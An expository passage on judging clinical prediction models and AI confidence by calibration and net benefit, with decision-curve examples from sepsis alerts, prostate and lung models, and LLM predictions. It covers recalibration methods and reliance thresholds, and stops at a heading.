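Vickers and colleagues describe another model for the same decision. It estimates the risk of high-grade cancer in men with raised PSA, and they judge it over the same thresholds as their marker, 5% to 20%. The model has an AUC of 0.82, but the true risks are about 50% higher than predicted. For example, among men with a predicted risk close to 10%, about 15% have high-grade cancer.

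For a study of 1,000 men, the model's lead over biopsying everyone would be:

| Threshold | Lead in net true positives per 1,000 men | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | −5 to 8 |
| 10% | 14 | 1 to 25 |
| 15% | 36 | 18 to 52 |
| 20% | 63 | 41 to 86 |

The lead of 14 at a threshold of 10% equals the benefit of avoiding 126 biopsies per 1,000 men without missing any cancers. The model is worse than biopsying everyone only at very low thresholds that no urologist would normally use.

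A hospital that looked only at calibration might well have rejected this model, because it understates men's risk by a third. At a threshold of 10%, though, the error changes the decision only for men with a stated risk between about 6.7% and 10%, whose actual risk is between 10% and 15%. The loss is at most 56 net true positives per 1,000 of these men, and it falls to zero at the lower end of the range.

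Vickers and colleagues call this model hypothetical, so it only illustrates what can happen. The Liverpool Lung Project model, which doctors can use to decide who should have CT screening for lung cancer, is a real example. In a group of patients from Harvard, about 30% more people had lung cancer than the model predicted, and its AUC of 0.76 was hardly better than the 0.74 for the number of years a person had smoked. Even so, at every reasonable threshold the model had a higher net benefit than using smoking duration or screening everyone.

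A psychiatric practice in Montana had to decide which outpatients to contact before they reached a crisis. Havlik, Tyrrell and colleagues (2026), in *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation*, predicted emergency visits for psychiatric or substance-related problems within 30 days. They set the cut-off to catch about a third of these events, based on how many patients the practice could contact. The resulting risk threshold of about 8% implied that a needless contact was about one eleventh as bad as a missed emergency.

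The calibration slope was 1.36 and the intercept 1.08. Both figures suggest that the model understated the higher risks, although Havlik and colleagues describe it as somewhat overconfident there. At the chosen cut-off, 29% of the model's alarms preceded an emergency visit. Since 29% is far above 8%, the practice was right to contact these patients whatever risk the model had predicted for them. The net benefit was 8.0 per 1,000 predictions, out of a possible 21. Adjusting for the recent rate of emergencies barely changed the decision curve.

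A reviewer who had seen only the slope and intercept might have asked for this model to be recalibrated before use, delaying it for little gain. But the evidence is thin, because only 68 patients in the test group had an emergency visit and the 95% confidence interval for net benefit runs from 1.0 to 19.4. Havlik and colleagues also derived the relative harm of the two errors from the practice's capacity. The 11-to-1 ratio therefore reflects staffing, and nobody has shown that patients or clinicians would agree with it.

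A model can also be miscalibrated over only part of its risk range. *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators* tests a pediatric sepsis model on patients outside its training data. Predicted risks matched observed risks over part of the range but not at the high end, and net benefit was positive at a range of thresholds. An error confined to high predicted risks matters little if doctors investigate sepsis at much lower risks.

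### A sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treating it raise mortality. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, supplies a model that gives every adult patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the model's second version by August 2025. A high score prompts staff to assess the patient, but there is no agreed threshold.

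Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured both the model's calibration and its net benefit on 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. Clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers compared three definitions of sepsis. Researchers generally use Sepsis-3, and the hospitals had trained the model on it. SEP-1 is the basis for quality reporting to Medicare, and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is used for public health surveillance.

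| Definition | Visits with sepsis | ECE | AUC | Standardised net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.05 | 0.89 | Higher |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.07 | 0.94 | Higher |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.06 | 0.85 | Lower |

The model has its worst expected calibration error (ECE) on the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but SEP-1 is one of the two definitions on which it has the highest standardised net benefit (net benefit as a share of its maximum). Its standardised net benefit is lowest on the ASE definition, even though its ECE is better there than on SEP-1. Someone who used calibration to judge which definition the alert is more useful for would therefore have ranked SEP-1 and ASE in the wrong order.

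Each ECE, though small in absolute terms, is larger than the share of visits with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues explain that the scores are not meant as probabilities, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. Even at the highest scores, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

A hospital can live with this if it picks its cut-off from its own records. At a cut-off of 9 points, the model flagged 21.2% of visits and caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, and 11.4% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many patients the staff would assess to find one case:

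| Threshold | Assessments worth doing to find one case | Net benefit of the 9-point cut-off per 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 20% | 5 | −23 |

Dutta and colleagues similarly conclude that the model has a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. An alert that prompts a nurse to check the patient may meet that condition, but one that leads directly to antibiotics probably doesn't.

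Wong and colleagues tested the same model on 227,091 visits in four other health systems. They plotted its calibration at each site but did not report net benefit. Their results show why each hospital needs its own cut-off. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need a cut-off of 14 points, while Emory Healthcare would need 37. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

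At those cut-offs, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. Following the alert is better than ignoring it only for someone whose threshold is below the figure for their site. The threshold must be much lower if staff have to respond to every alert, because the model can flag the same patient many times. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours, so responding to each one makes sense only at a threshold below about 3% to 5%.

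### A language model compared with intensive care specialists

Some patients develop delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to part of the brain, usually between days 3 and 14 after an aneurysm bleeds into the space around the brain. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive care specialists to predict the condition from the records of 216 patients at a hospital in Antalya, Turkey. The decision was whether to classify a patient as high-risk, for closer monitoring or more scans. The researchers did not set a threshold for that decision.

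The model and the specialists first made predictions from the day 1 data, then new predictions with data from day 3 and day 5 added. The main analysis covers 201 patients, 60 of whom developed ischaemia.

| Data available | AUC of the model | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.703 | −0.04 | 0.81 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 0.709 | −0.24 | 0.90 |
| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 0.747 | −0.35 | 0.97 |

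The specialists' AUCs ranged from 0.712 to 0.764. By day 5 the model overestimated risk, and patients with a predicted risk of 30% had an actual risk of about 23%. At a threshold of 20%, this error would change the decision only for patients with a predicted risk between 20% and about 26%.

The model had a higher net benefit than either default strategy, mainly at low to moderate thresholds, and its decision curves largely overlapped with the specialists' curves. The day 1 predictions had the best calibration intercept, meaning they were about right on average, but they also had the lowest AUC. The overestimation on day 5 was too small to cancel out the model's net benefit.

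The overlap with the specialists is weaker evidence than it seems, because the specialists chose one of four ranges instead of giving exact percentages. They could not distinguish a patient they would have put at 15% from one they would have put at 24%. Ay and colleagues replaced the ranges with their midpoints (12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%), so the specialists' curve is identical to treating everyone at any threshold below 12.5%, and their decisions don't change between 12.5% and 37.5%. When the researchers reduced the model's answers to the same four ranges, its AUC on day 1 fell to 0.666, and they could no longer show that it was about as good as the specialists at that stage.

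The improvement by day 5 may not be real either. Sixteen of the 60 patients already showed signs of ischaemia by then, so the model may have been detecting the condition instead of predicting it. Without those patients, its AUC on day 5 was 0.710. The study also left out patients who died before day 5, who were generally the most severely ill.

Besides giving percentages, the model and the specialists labelled each patient's risk as low, moderate or high. The model gave the "low" label to between 3.3% and 11.7% of the patients who later developed ischaemia, and the specialists to between 11.7% and 23.3%. The model's rate was lower because it was more cautious with all patients. It also gave the "low" label to only 30.5% of the patients who stayed well, compared with about 53% for the specialists. In a group of 100 such patients, acting on the model's labels instead of the specialists' would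 catch roughly three more cases and mean monitoring about 16 more people unnecessarily. That is worthwhile only for someone whose risk threshold for monitoring is below roughly 16%.

Ay and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in each risk estimate. Its average confidence was about 74% when it was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong. Its stated confidence therefore gave doctors little help in choosing which risk estimates to trust, although the estimates themselves were of some use for choosing whom to monitor.

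### How often studies report both measures

Most validation studies don't report enough to make comparisons like these. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews machine-learning models that predict the outcome of heart surgery and tabulates six representative studies. All six reported the AUC. Two reported calibration and two reported decision curves, but only one reported both. The reviewers chose the six to show the variety in the field, so one in six is not an estimate for medicine as a whole. They also cite broader reviews in which calibration was the measure researchers most often left out.

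The study that measured both calibration and net benefit used records of 227,087 patients from a British national registry. Its machine-learning models predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of about 0.83, against 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, the standard score. The models were no better calibrated than EuroSCORE II. The decision curves suggested that some of them had a higher net benefit, but the researchers judged the clinical effect modest. A hospital comparing only calibration would have had no reason to switch from EuroSCORE II, and even with the decision curves it would have had only a weak one.

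The other studies in the table reported either calibration or net benefit, but not both. A French study of 165,640 patients reported decision curves without calibration, so a surgeon can't tell whether the model's percentages are accurate enough to quote to a patient who asks about the risk of dying. An American study reported nearly perfect calibration and tested its model at two outside hospitals, but it didn't report a decision curve, so a surgeon can't tell whether using the model would lead to better choices.

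*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a systematic review of models for patients with sepsis, found that fewer than half of the studies validated their models outside the original data, and that many relied on the same few public databases. Outside validation matters for both calibration and net benefit, because the testicular cancer model's problems appeared only when Van Calster and Vickers tested it in another country.

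### Calculated decisions and actual outcomes

Net benefit in all of these studies describes what would have happened if doctors had followed the model exactly. In the Mass General Brigham study, clinicians never saw the scores. In the prostate studies, researchers could count the cancers that doctors would have missed by following the models only because the men had biopsies regardless of the models' predictions.

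The calculation also assumes that every true positive brings the same benefit, which is doubtful for alerts. An alert counts as a true positive even if the doctor already suspects sepsis and the alert changes nothing. Dutta and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the predictions made before certain clinical steps. The AUC for Sepsis-3 held up when the cutoff was the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the cutoff was the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may therefore come from patients whom doctors were already investigating.

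To learn whether patients benefit, researchers have to compare outcomes with and without the model. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure the model's effect on mortality. Dutta and colleagues found only one study of Epic's sepsis alert that suggested better outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would have fallen even if the alert had prevented no deaths.

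## Recalibration and the decisions it improves or worsens

To recalibrate a model, researchers take patients whose outcomes they know, fit a curve from stated probability to observed frequency, and use it to convert every later probability. The recalibration gain derived earlier assumes that this curve is exactly right. In practice researchers estimate it, often from few patients, and a poor estimate can move patients from the right side of a threshold to the wrong side.

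### How the main methods work

Most methods work with the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit.

Intercept correction adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, chosen so that the average predicted risk equals the event rate. This corrects a model whose predicted risks are too high or too low overall, but not one whose risks are too extreme.

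Logistic recalibration, which computer scientists call Platt scaling, also multiplies the log-odds by a slope b:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Researchers find a and b with a logistic regression of the outcomes on the old log-odds. A slope below 1 pulls extreme probabilities towards the middle, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. Temperature scaling, a common choice for neural networks, adjusts only the slope.

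Beta calibration uses separate slopes for the two parts of the log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × ln p − c × ln(1 − p)

If b and c are equal, this is logistic recalibration. If they differ, the method can correct low probabilities more than high ones, or the reverse.

Isotonic regression allows the recalibration curve to take any shape that never falls. It goes through the cases in order of stated probability. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined frequency, so the resulting curve is a series of flat steps.

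The table applies each method to the invented model for 100 patients, whose risks were too extreme.

| Stated risk | Observed frequency | Intercept correction | Logistic | Beta | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 47% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 73% | 70% | 70% |

Intercept correction changes nothing, because the average stated risk already equals the event rate of 42%. Logistic recalibration fits closely, with a slope of 0.52. Beta calibration fits exactly only because it has three parameters for three groups, and it would also leave some error with real data.

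Logistic recalibration improved the model's calibration overall, but the small errors in the logistic column can make some decisions worse. At a threshold of 48%, the original model correctly flagged the 40 patients with a 50% risk. After recalibration, their stated risk is 47%, so they go untreated, a loss of 15 net true positives per 1,000 patients.

Intercept correction never changes how patients rank by risk, and logistic recalibration preserves the ranking as long as the slope is positive. Russell (2020), in *Targeted Recalibration Using Single-knot Splines*, notes that beta calibration also preserves it if neither slope is negative. Under these conditions, the methods leave the AUC unchanged. Isotonic regression never reverses two patients, but it can give them the same probability, and these ties can lower the AUC slightly. None of the methods can separate patients who received the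 same risk from the original model.

### Recalibrating or moving the cut-off

For a single decision with an agreed threshold, changing the cut-off works as well as recalibrating the model, provided that the recalibration curve always rises. In the invented model, a treatment threshold of 15% after logistic recalibration selects the same patients as a threshold of 4.5% on the original percentages.

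Recalibration is more useful when decisions use different thresholds, since each would otherwise need its own cut-off, or when people read the number itself. A man who is told that his risk is 8% will plan around 8%, even if his doctor knows that when this model predicts 8%, the actual risk is 12%.

Recalibration also matters when someone combines the probability with other evidence. Suppose the man with a stated risk of 8% and an actual risk of 12% has a further test, and a positive result triples the odds of cancer. His doctor would calculate a new risk of 21% if she started from 8%, and 29% if she started from 12%. If the threshold for the next step is 25%, he would reach it only if she started from his actual risk. A hospital that had lowered its cut-off for the first decision instead of recalibrating would still get this second decision wrong.

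### Recalibration aimed at the threshold

Ordinary logistic recalibration gives every patient the same weight. If most patients have predicted risks far from the decision threshold, they largely determine the curve, and it may fit poorly near the threshold, where decisions change. Mishra and colleagues propose two ways to prioritise the fit near the threshold.

The first gives each patient a weight that depends on o, the observed event rate among patients with similar stated risks:

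weight = exp(−(o − t)²/λ)

With a threshold of 30% and λ set to 0.01, patients whose event rate is 30% get a weight of 1, those at 40% get 0.37 and those at 50% get 0.02. A larger λ makes the weights more equal. Researchers can instead give full weight to everyone within a range of risks and a lower weight to everyone outside it. The second method keeps equal weights but limits a and b to values that bring net benefit within one standard error of the highest that recalibration could achieve, then picks the best overall fit among them.

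A more recent variant, local Platt scaling, fits the logistic curve to the cases around the threshold. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (2026) uses it as a comparison for models trained directly to increase net benefit.

In Russell's method, the curve consists of two straight lines on the log-odds scale that meet at a point called a knot. The knot belongs at the stated risk for which the observed event rate equals the threshold. In a miscalibrated model, that stated risk differs from the threshold. In one of Russell's illustrations, the threshold is 30%, but patients with a stated risk of 12% have an event rate of 30%, so the knot goes at 12%.

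Russell compared the methods in simulations, fitting each to 500 patients and testing it on 10 million. The table gives the average standardised net benefit, as a percentage of the maximum, at a threshold of 30%.

| Error in the original model | Original | Logistic | Constrained logistic | Beta | Single-knot spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 43.3 | 45.0 | 45.4 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
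| Too low everywhere | 48.7 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| Too high near the threshold, too low elsewhere | 43.7 | 46.3 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Too high everywhere | 28.8 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.9 | 43.3 |

When the model overestimated every risk, ordinary logistic recalibration achieved most of the possible improvement. The spline had its largest advantage when the errors near the threshold and elsewhere were in opposite directions, because one straight line can't correct both. In the first row, placing the knot at a stated risk of 30% gave 49.4, so part of the gain came from putting the knot in the right place. In two other settings with a threshold of 7.5%, beta calibration did about as well as the spline, and ordinary logistic recalibration didn't improve net benefit.

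Targeting recalibration at the decision threshold requires enough patients near it. In a simulation like the one in the first row, Mishra and colleagues found that weighting raised standardised net benefit from 0.457 to 0.499 when they had 10,000 patients for recalibration. With 500 patients, so few were near the threshold that their procedure chose nearly equal weights, and weighted and ordinary recalibration both reached 0.446.

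They also tried the methods on an American score for ten-year cardiovascular risk. Guidelines recommended statins at a predicted risk of 7.5% or more. Ordinary recalibration came close to the maximum net benefit among 4,830 participants in a multi-ethnic study, but not among the 538 Black men, whose average predicted risk was 12.5% and event rate was 7.1%. For these men, after a correction for overfitting, standardised net benefit was 0.165 with ordinary recalibration (95% confidence interval −0.082 to 0.411) and 0.295 with weighting (0.013 to 0.577), a difference of about nine net true positives per 1,000 men. The intervals largely overlap and only about 38 of the men had an event, so the advantage may be due to chance.

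Targeting worsens calibration away from the threshold. Mishra and colleagues accept this because errors there don't change the decision. But the worse calibration also removes most of the reasons to prefer recalibration to a new cut-off, since patients can no longer take the percentages at face value and doctors can't use them at very different thresholds. Targeting seems most useful when the reasonable thresholds fall within a narrow range, such as the 5% to 10% that Mishra and colleagues suggest for the cardiovascular score.

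### A better Brier score with worse decisions

Recalibration can improve a model's score and worsen its decisions in the same patients. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on three medical predictions: whether a patient would die from sepsis within 30 days, whether stomach cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and whether a patient with acute leukaemia had the promyelocytic type.

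Bigan and Dufour gave the models the records and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients in the prompt and had them predict the outcome for a new patient. They calculated each predicted probability from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. They repeated this with nine sets of example patients and tested each set on 400 other patients. They recalibrated using only the same 10 to 50 example patients, holding out one at a time.

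The raw probabilities were nearly all close to 0% or 100%, and their Brier score was very poor. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration each improved the Brier score to about that of the best conventional models, which Bigan and Dufour had not recalibrated. But on the stomach cancer and leukaemia data, Platt scaling lowered net benefit. Isotonic regression and beta calibration did clearly better.

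Bigan and Dufour explain that Platt scaling squeezed all the probabilities into a narrow band. For stomach cancer, the band was centred near 50%, in the middle of the range of thresholds they considered relevant. If the whole band is above a doctor's threshold, she treats everyone, and if it is below, she treats no one, so the model no longer affects her decisions.

The next table shows the resulting loss. It gives the average net benefit of treating everyone over each range of thresholds, calculated from the number of events in each data set. The last column gives the net benefit of perfect predictions.

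| Prediction | Event rate | Thresholds | Treat everyone | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from sepsis | 15.9% | 5% to 30% | −0.028 | 0.159 |
| Spread of stomach cancer | 55.8% | 30% to 60% | 0.176 | 0.558 |
| Promyelocytic leukaemia | 12.3% | 2% to 15% | 0.040 | 0.123 |

If Platt scaling gave every leukaemia patient a probability above 15%, net benefit would be 0.040 no matter how well the model ranked the patients.

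Raw probabilities close to 0% and 100% are poorly calibrated, but they avoid this problem. Almost any threshold falls between the low and high probabilities, so the doctor follows the model's yes-or-no answer. Suppose 560 of 1,000 patients have cancer that has spread. A model answers "yes" for 580 patients, 450 of whom have it, and "no" for 420, 110 of whom have it. The table compares three ways of turning these answers into probabilities.

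| Probability for "yes" and "no" | Brier score | Net benefit at 30% | Net benefit at 40% | Net benefit at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 100% and 0% | 0.240 | 0.394 | 0.363 | 0.291 |
| Squeezed: 60% and 50% | 0.224 | 0.371 | 0.267 | 0.291 |
| Observed: 78% and 26% | 0.182 | 0.394 | 0.363 | 0.291 |

Squeezing the probabilities improves the Brier score because the model no longer states its wrong answers with complete certainty. At a threshold of 40%, however, it reduces net true positives by 97 per 1,000 patients, because a doctor now treats everyone. A doctor could avoid this loss by raising her cut-off for the squeezed probabilities to 55%, since they still rank the patients correctly. Even perfect recalibration is no better than the raw probabilities at these thresholds, because it leads to the same decisions.

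The logistic curve's two parameters are enough to produce both 78% and 26%, so the curve's form isn't the problem in this example. In the study, the small number of patients probably contributed to the poor fit. With ten example patients, a sepsis or leukaemia set might include only one event. When a set had only one and Bigan and Dufour held out the patient who had it, no events remained to learn from, so they set the probability to 50%.

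They chose beta calibration for their main results. Its average calibration curve across the nine sets of example patients was reasonably good, but the curves for individual sets varied widely. A hospital with 20 patients has only one such set and doesn't have another 400 patients for testing, so it couldn't tell whether recalibration had helped.

### More decisions without referral

Many AI systems refer uncertain cases elsewhere, and recalibration changes which ones they refer. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge from written descriptions whether lung nodules were malignant. The model decided a case itself if the estimated probability of malignancy was at most 22% or at least 78%. It passed the rest to Certain-Net, an image model trained for this task.

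Islam and colleagues compared the model's stated probabilities with the same probabilities after Platt scaling, on 955 nodules:

| | Stated probabilities | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.0845 | 0.0421 |
| Brier score | 0.1239 | 0.1230 |
| Nodules the language model decided itself | 65.5% | 76.5% |
| F1 score of the whole system | 0.878 | 0.882 |

The F1 score combines the share of malignant nodules the system finds with the share of its "malignant" answers that are right. If both versions of the system found the same number of malignant nodules, the rise in F1 means about five fewer false alarms among 955 nodules, which could be chance. The language model also decided 106 more nodules itself, which is a clearer change.

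Fewer referrals with no more errors would be an improvement, though a small one when a referral only means running another program. But the comparison doesn't show that recalibration was needed to achieve it. Platt scaling keeps the order of the nodules, so suitable cut-offs on the original probabilities would have selected the same cases. Islam and colleagues used cut-offs of 22% and 78% for both versions, but chose them to suit the recalibrated one. A fairer test would choose the best cut-offs for each version or compare the versions' errors at the same referral rate.

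Whether the decisions are better also depends on how harmful each error is. The language model labels a nodule benign, without a referral, at any probability up to 22%. A doctor who would investigate any nodule with at least a 10% risk of cancer would want to investigate those between 10% and 22%. If some of the 106 extra decisions are in that range, she would be worse off. Islam and colleagues don't report net benefit, which would have weighed such cases. Their reference labels are radiologists' ratings rather than biopsy results, and they left out nodules that the radiologists found ambiguous.

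One theoretical argument for calibration is that it makes referral close to optimal. It rests on a proof that the system's extra error, compared with an ideal referral rule, is at most twice the model's average probability error plus the share of cases in which the system and the ideal rule disagree about referral. The probability error is how far the model's prediction is from each nodule's own true probability, and a low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee that it is small. For example, predicting the overall malignancy rate of 55% for every nodule would bring the ECE to zero but refer every case.

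### Changed event rates and small samples

The event rate often differs between the data on which researchers train a model and the patients for whom doctors use it. If the disease otherwise looks the same in both groups, the right correction follows from the two rates, as Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, set out:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the event in the new group)/(odds of the event in the training data)

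This is an intercept correction, and it needs only the two event rates.

Researchers sometimes deliberately change the outcome rate in their training data. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict which children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, would have medium or giant coronary artery aneurysms. Only 39 of the 1,635 children in the training data had them. To give the algorithm more cases to learn from, the researchers resampled the data until 802 of 1,635 records, or 49%, had the outcome.

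The resulting model greatly overestimated risk. In the validation group from the same hospital in Suzhou, it predicted about 300 cases where there were 16, a ratio of observed to expected events of 0.054. By the formula, the model's odds should be multiplied by 0.025, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes about 2.5%. A doctor with a threshold of 10% would need a cut-off of about 81% on the model's uncorrected predictions.

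Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the intercept from the validation group itself, which brought the ratio to 1.00. That result was guaranteed because they fitted and tested the correction on the same children, as Van Calster and Vickers did with their testicular cancer model. The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It ran from 0.50 to 2.00, which is wide because there were only 16 events. The calibration slope stayed at 0.94 and the AUC at 0.732.

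The Brier score improved from 0.201 to 0.022, but giving every child the event rate of 2.3% would also score 0.022. The improvement therefore shows that the average risk is now right, but provides almost no evidence about whether the model can identify the children who need closer attention. The decision curve is more informative. It shows that the corrected model does better than both default strategies at thresholds from 1% to 28%.

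Recalibration also makes old cut-offs obsolete. The online calculator for this model offers 50.2% as a reference point for sorting children by risk. An uncorrected prediction of 50.2% corresponds to a real risk of about 2.5%, close to the event rate. A doctor who applied the same cut-off to corrected probabilities would flag only children with a risk above about 50%, and would miss nearly every case.

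At a second hospital, in Fuzhou, 9.7% of the children had such aneurysms. The uncorrected model again predicted too many, with a ratio of 0.21, and Zhang and colleagues fitted a new intercept there. If Fuzhou had used Suzhou's correction, the model would have predicted too few. If the event rate were the only difference between the hospitals, the model would have given a Fuzhou child with a real risk of 20% a predicted risk of 5%, and a doctor with a threshold of 10% would not have acted.

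Fuzhou probably differed in more than its event rate. The calibration slope there was about 0.7, so even with the new intercept the model overestimated risks above 20%. It beat both default strategies only at thresholds from 7% to 22%. Correcting the slope as well might have helped, but Zhang and colleagues had too few events (43) to estimate it precisely. Its confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.99.

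When the new population is large enough, local recalibration can make a model useful at thresholds where it wasn't before. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* tested a British model on young adults with psychotic disorders in the Netherlands. The original model beat both default strategies only at thresholds of 25% or more, while the recalibrated version beat them at 17% or more. A Dutch clinic that would act at a risk of 20% therefore had good reason to recalibrate the model before using it.

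In other populations, no recalibration helps. *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM* examined scores that predict complications and deaths after liver surgery. For clinically relevant complications, the recalibrated score had an average net benefit of 0.645 at thresholds from 5% to 50%, exactly the same as treating everyone as high-risk. The net benefit figures imply that about 75% of patients had such complications. With a rate that high, a model can beat treating everyone at these thresholds only if it identifies patients whose risk is well below average, and recalibration can't give it that ability.

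## How sure an AI must be before relying on it pays

Net benefit can also measure how useful an AI's stated confidence is for deciding when to rely on the AI. The event being predicted is that the AI's answer is correct, and acting means relying on that answer. A true positive is a correct answer that someone relies on, and a false positive is a wrong answer that someone relies on. The threshold is the lowest chance of being correct at which relying on the answer is worthwhile, and it depends on what the person would do without the AI.

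### Relying on an answer or going without

The simplest alternative to relying on an AI's answer is to abstain, leaving the question unanswered. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −t/(1 − t) and abstaining 0. If the answer is correct with probability p, relying on it has an expected value of (p − t)/(1 − t), the same as acting on an event risk. Relying is therefore at least as good as abstaining when p is at least t. For someone who thinks a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold t is 80%.

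Multiplying these payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), for example, multiplies them by 1 − t, so a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t.

The decision curve for reliance has two default strategies, always relying and never relying. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions. It states 95% confidence in 500 answers (90% of them right), 80% in 300 (80% right) and 60% in the remaining 200 (40% right).

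| Threshold | Weight of a wrong answer | Rely if stated confidence reaches the threshold | Always rely | Never rely | Rely after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.540 | 0.540 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0 | 0.433 |
| 85% | 5.7 | 0.167 | −0.533 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 92% | 11.5 | −0.125 | −1.875 | 0 | 0 |

The lines for always relying and never relying cross at 77%, the share of answers that are right. A person with no confidence figures should therefore always rely on the assistant if their threshold is below 77%, and never if it is above. The assistant is overconfident at both ends of its range, but this affects only people whose threshold is between 40% and 60% or between 90% and 95%.

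The effect can be large even for a recent model. In Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho's test on medical examination questions, someone with a threshold of 90% who believed the stated probabilities would get a net benefit of 0.18 per question from Jev but −0.38 from GPT-6 Sol, which was worse calibrated. They would do better never to use GPT-6 Sol. If they relied only on the half of each model's answers with the highest stated probabilities, the net benefit would be about 0.2 with either model.

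### Doing the work yourself

Most people who set an AI's answer aside still need an answer, and they have to work it out themselves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, derive the threshold for this choice. Let h be the probability that the person gets the answer right, c the cost of doing the work and L the loss from a wrong answer, with a right answer again worth 1. Relying pays when

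p − (1 − p)L ≥ h − (1 − h)L − c

which simplifies to

p ≥ h − c/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold. If c were zero, the threshold would equal h, and the person would use whichever source is right more often. A positive c lowers the threshold, because an AI slightly less accurate than the person can still be worth using if it saves effort.

Suppose a paralegal looks for a certain clause in contracts and is right 80% of the time. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer loses 3, and the effort of searching subtracts 0.2. Her reliance threshold is 0.80 − 0.2/4 = 0.75. If she does the work herself, her expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.2 = 0. The table shows her payoff if she believes the AI's stated confidence.

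| Stated confidence | Share right | Her choice | Payoff | Payoff of the better choice | Cost of the calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | Rely | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | Rely | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 85% | Do the work | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The stated 95% is ten points too high but does her no harm, since she would also rely on an answer with an 85% chance of being right. The stated 80% leads her to rely on answers she should have worked out herself. As with event risk, an error matters only if the stated and actual probabilities are on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss per case is then (1 + L) times the distance between the actual probability and the threshold, here 4 × 0.15 = 0.6.

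The same error can lower her payoff if she has a better alternative. Suppose a colleague could check each contract without mistakes, also reducing the payoff by 0.2. Then h is 1, and the threshold rises to 95%. The paralegal would still rely on the answers marked 95%, but she would now lose 0.4 on each, because relying yields 0.4 and a check would yield 0.8.

If a wrong answer loses 99 instead of 3, a person who can abstain should rely only on an answer with at least a 99% chance of being right. But the paralegal's threshold for relying instead of doing the work rises only from 75% to 79.8%, and it can never exceed 80%, because higher stakes make her own mistakes worse as well as the AI's. If she can abstain, she should do that rather than the work, which now has an expected payoff of −19.2.

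In all these cases, the reliance threshold is (L + v)/(1 + L), where v is the expected payoff of the best alternative to relying. If that alternative is abstaining without penalty, v is 0. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead penalizes a language model for declining a question it could have answered, because the user must then look for help elsewhere. With a penalty of 2 (v = −2) and a loss of 3 from a wrong answer (L = 3), the threshold is only 25%. In ConfTriage, where the alternative was another program, the right threshold would depend on that program's accuracy and cost.

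### What the formula assumes

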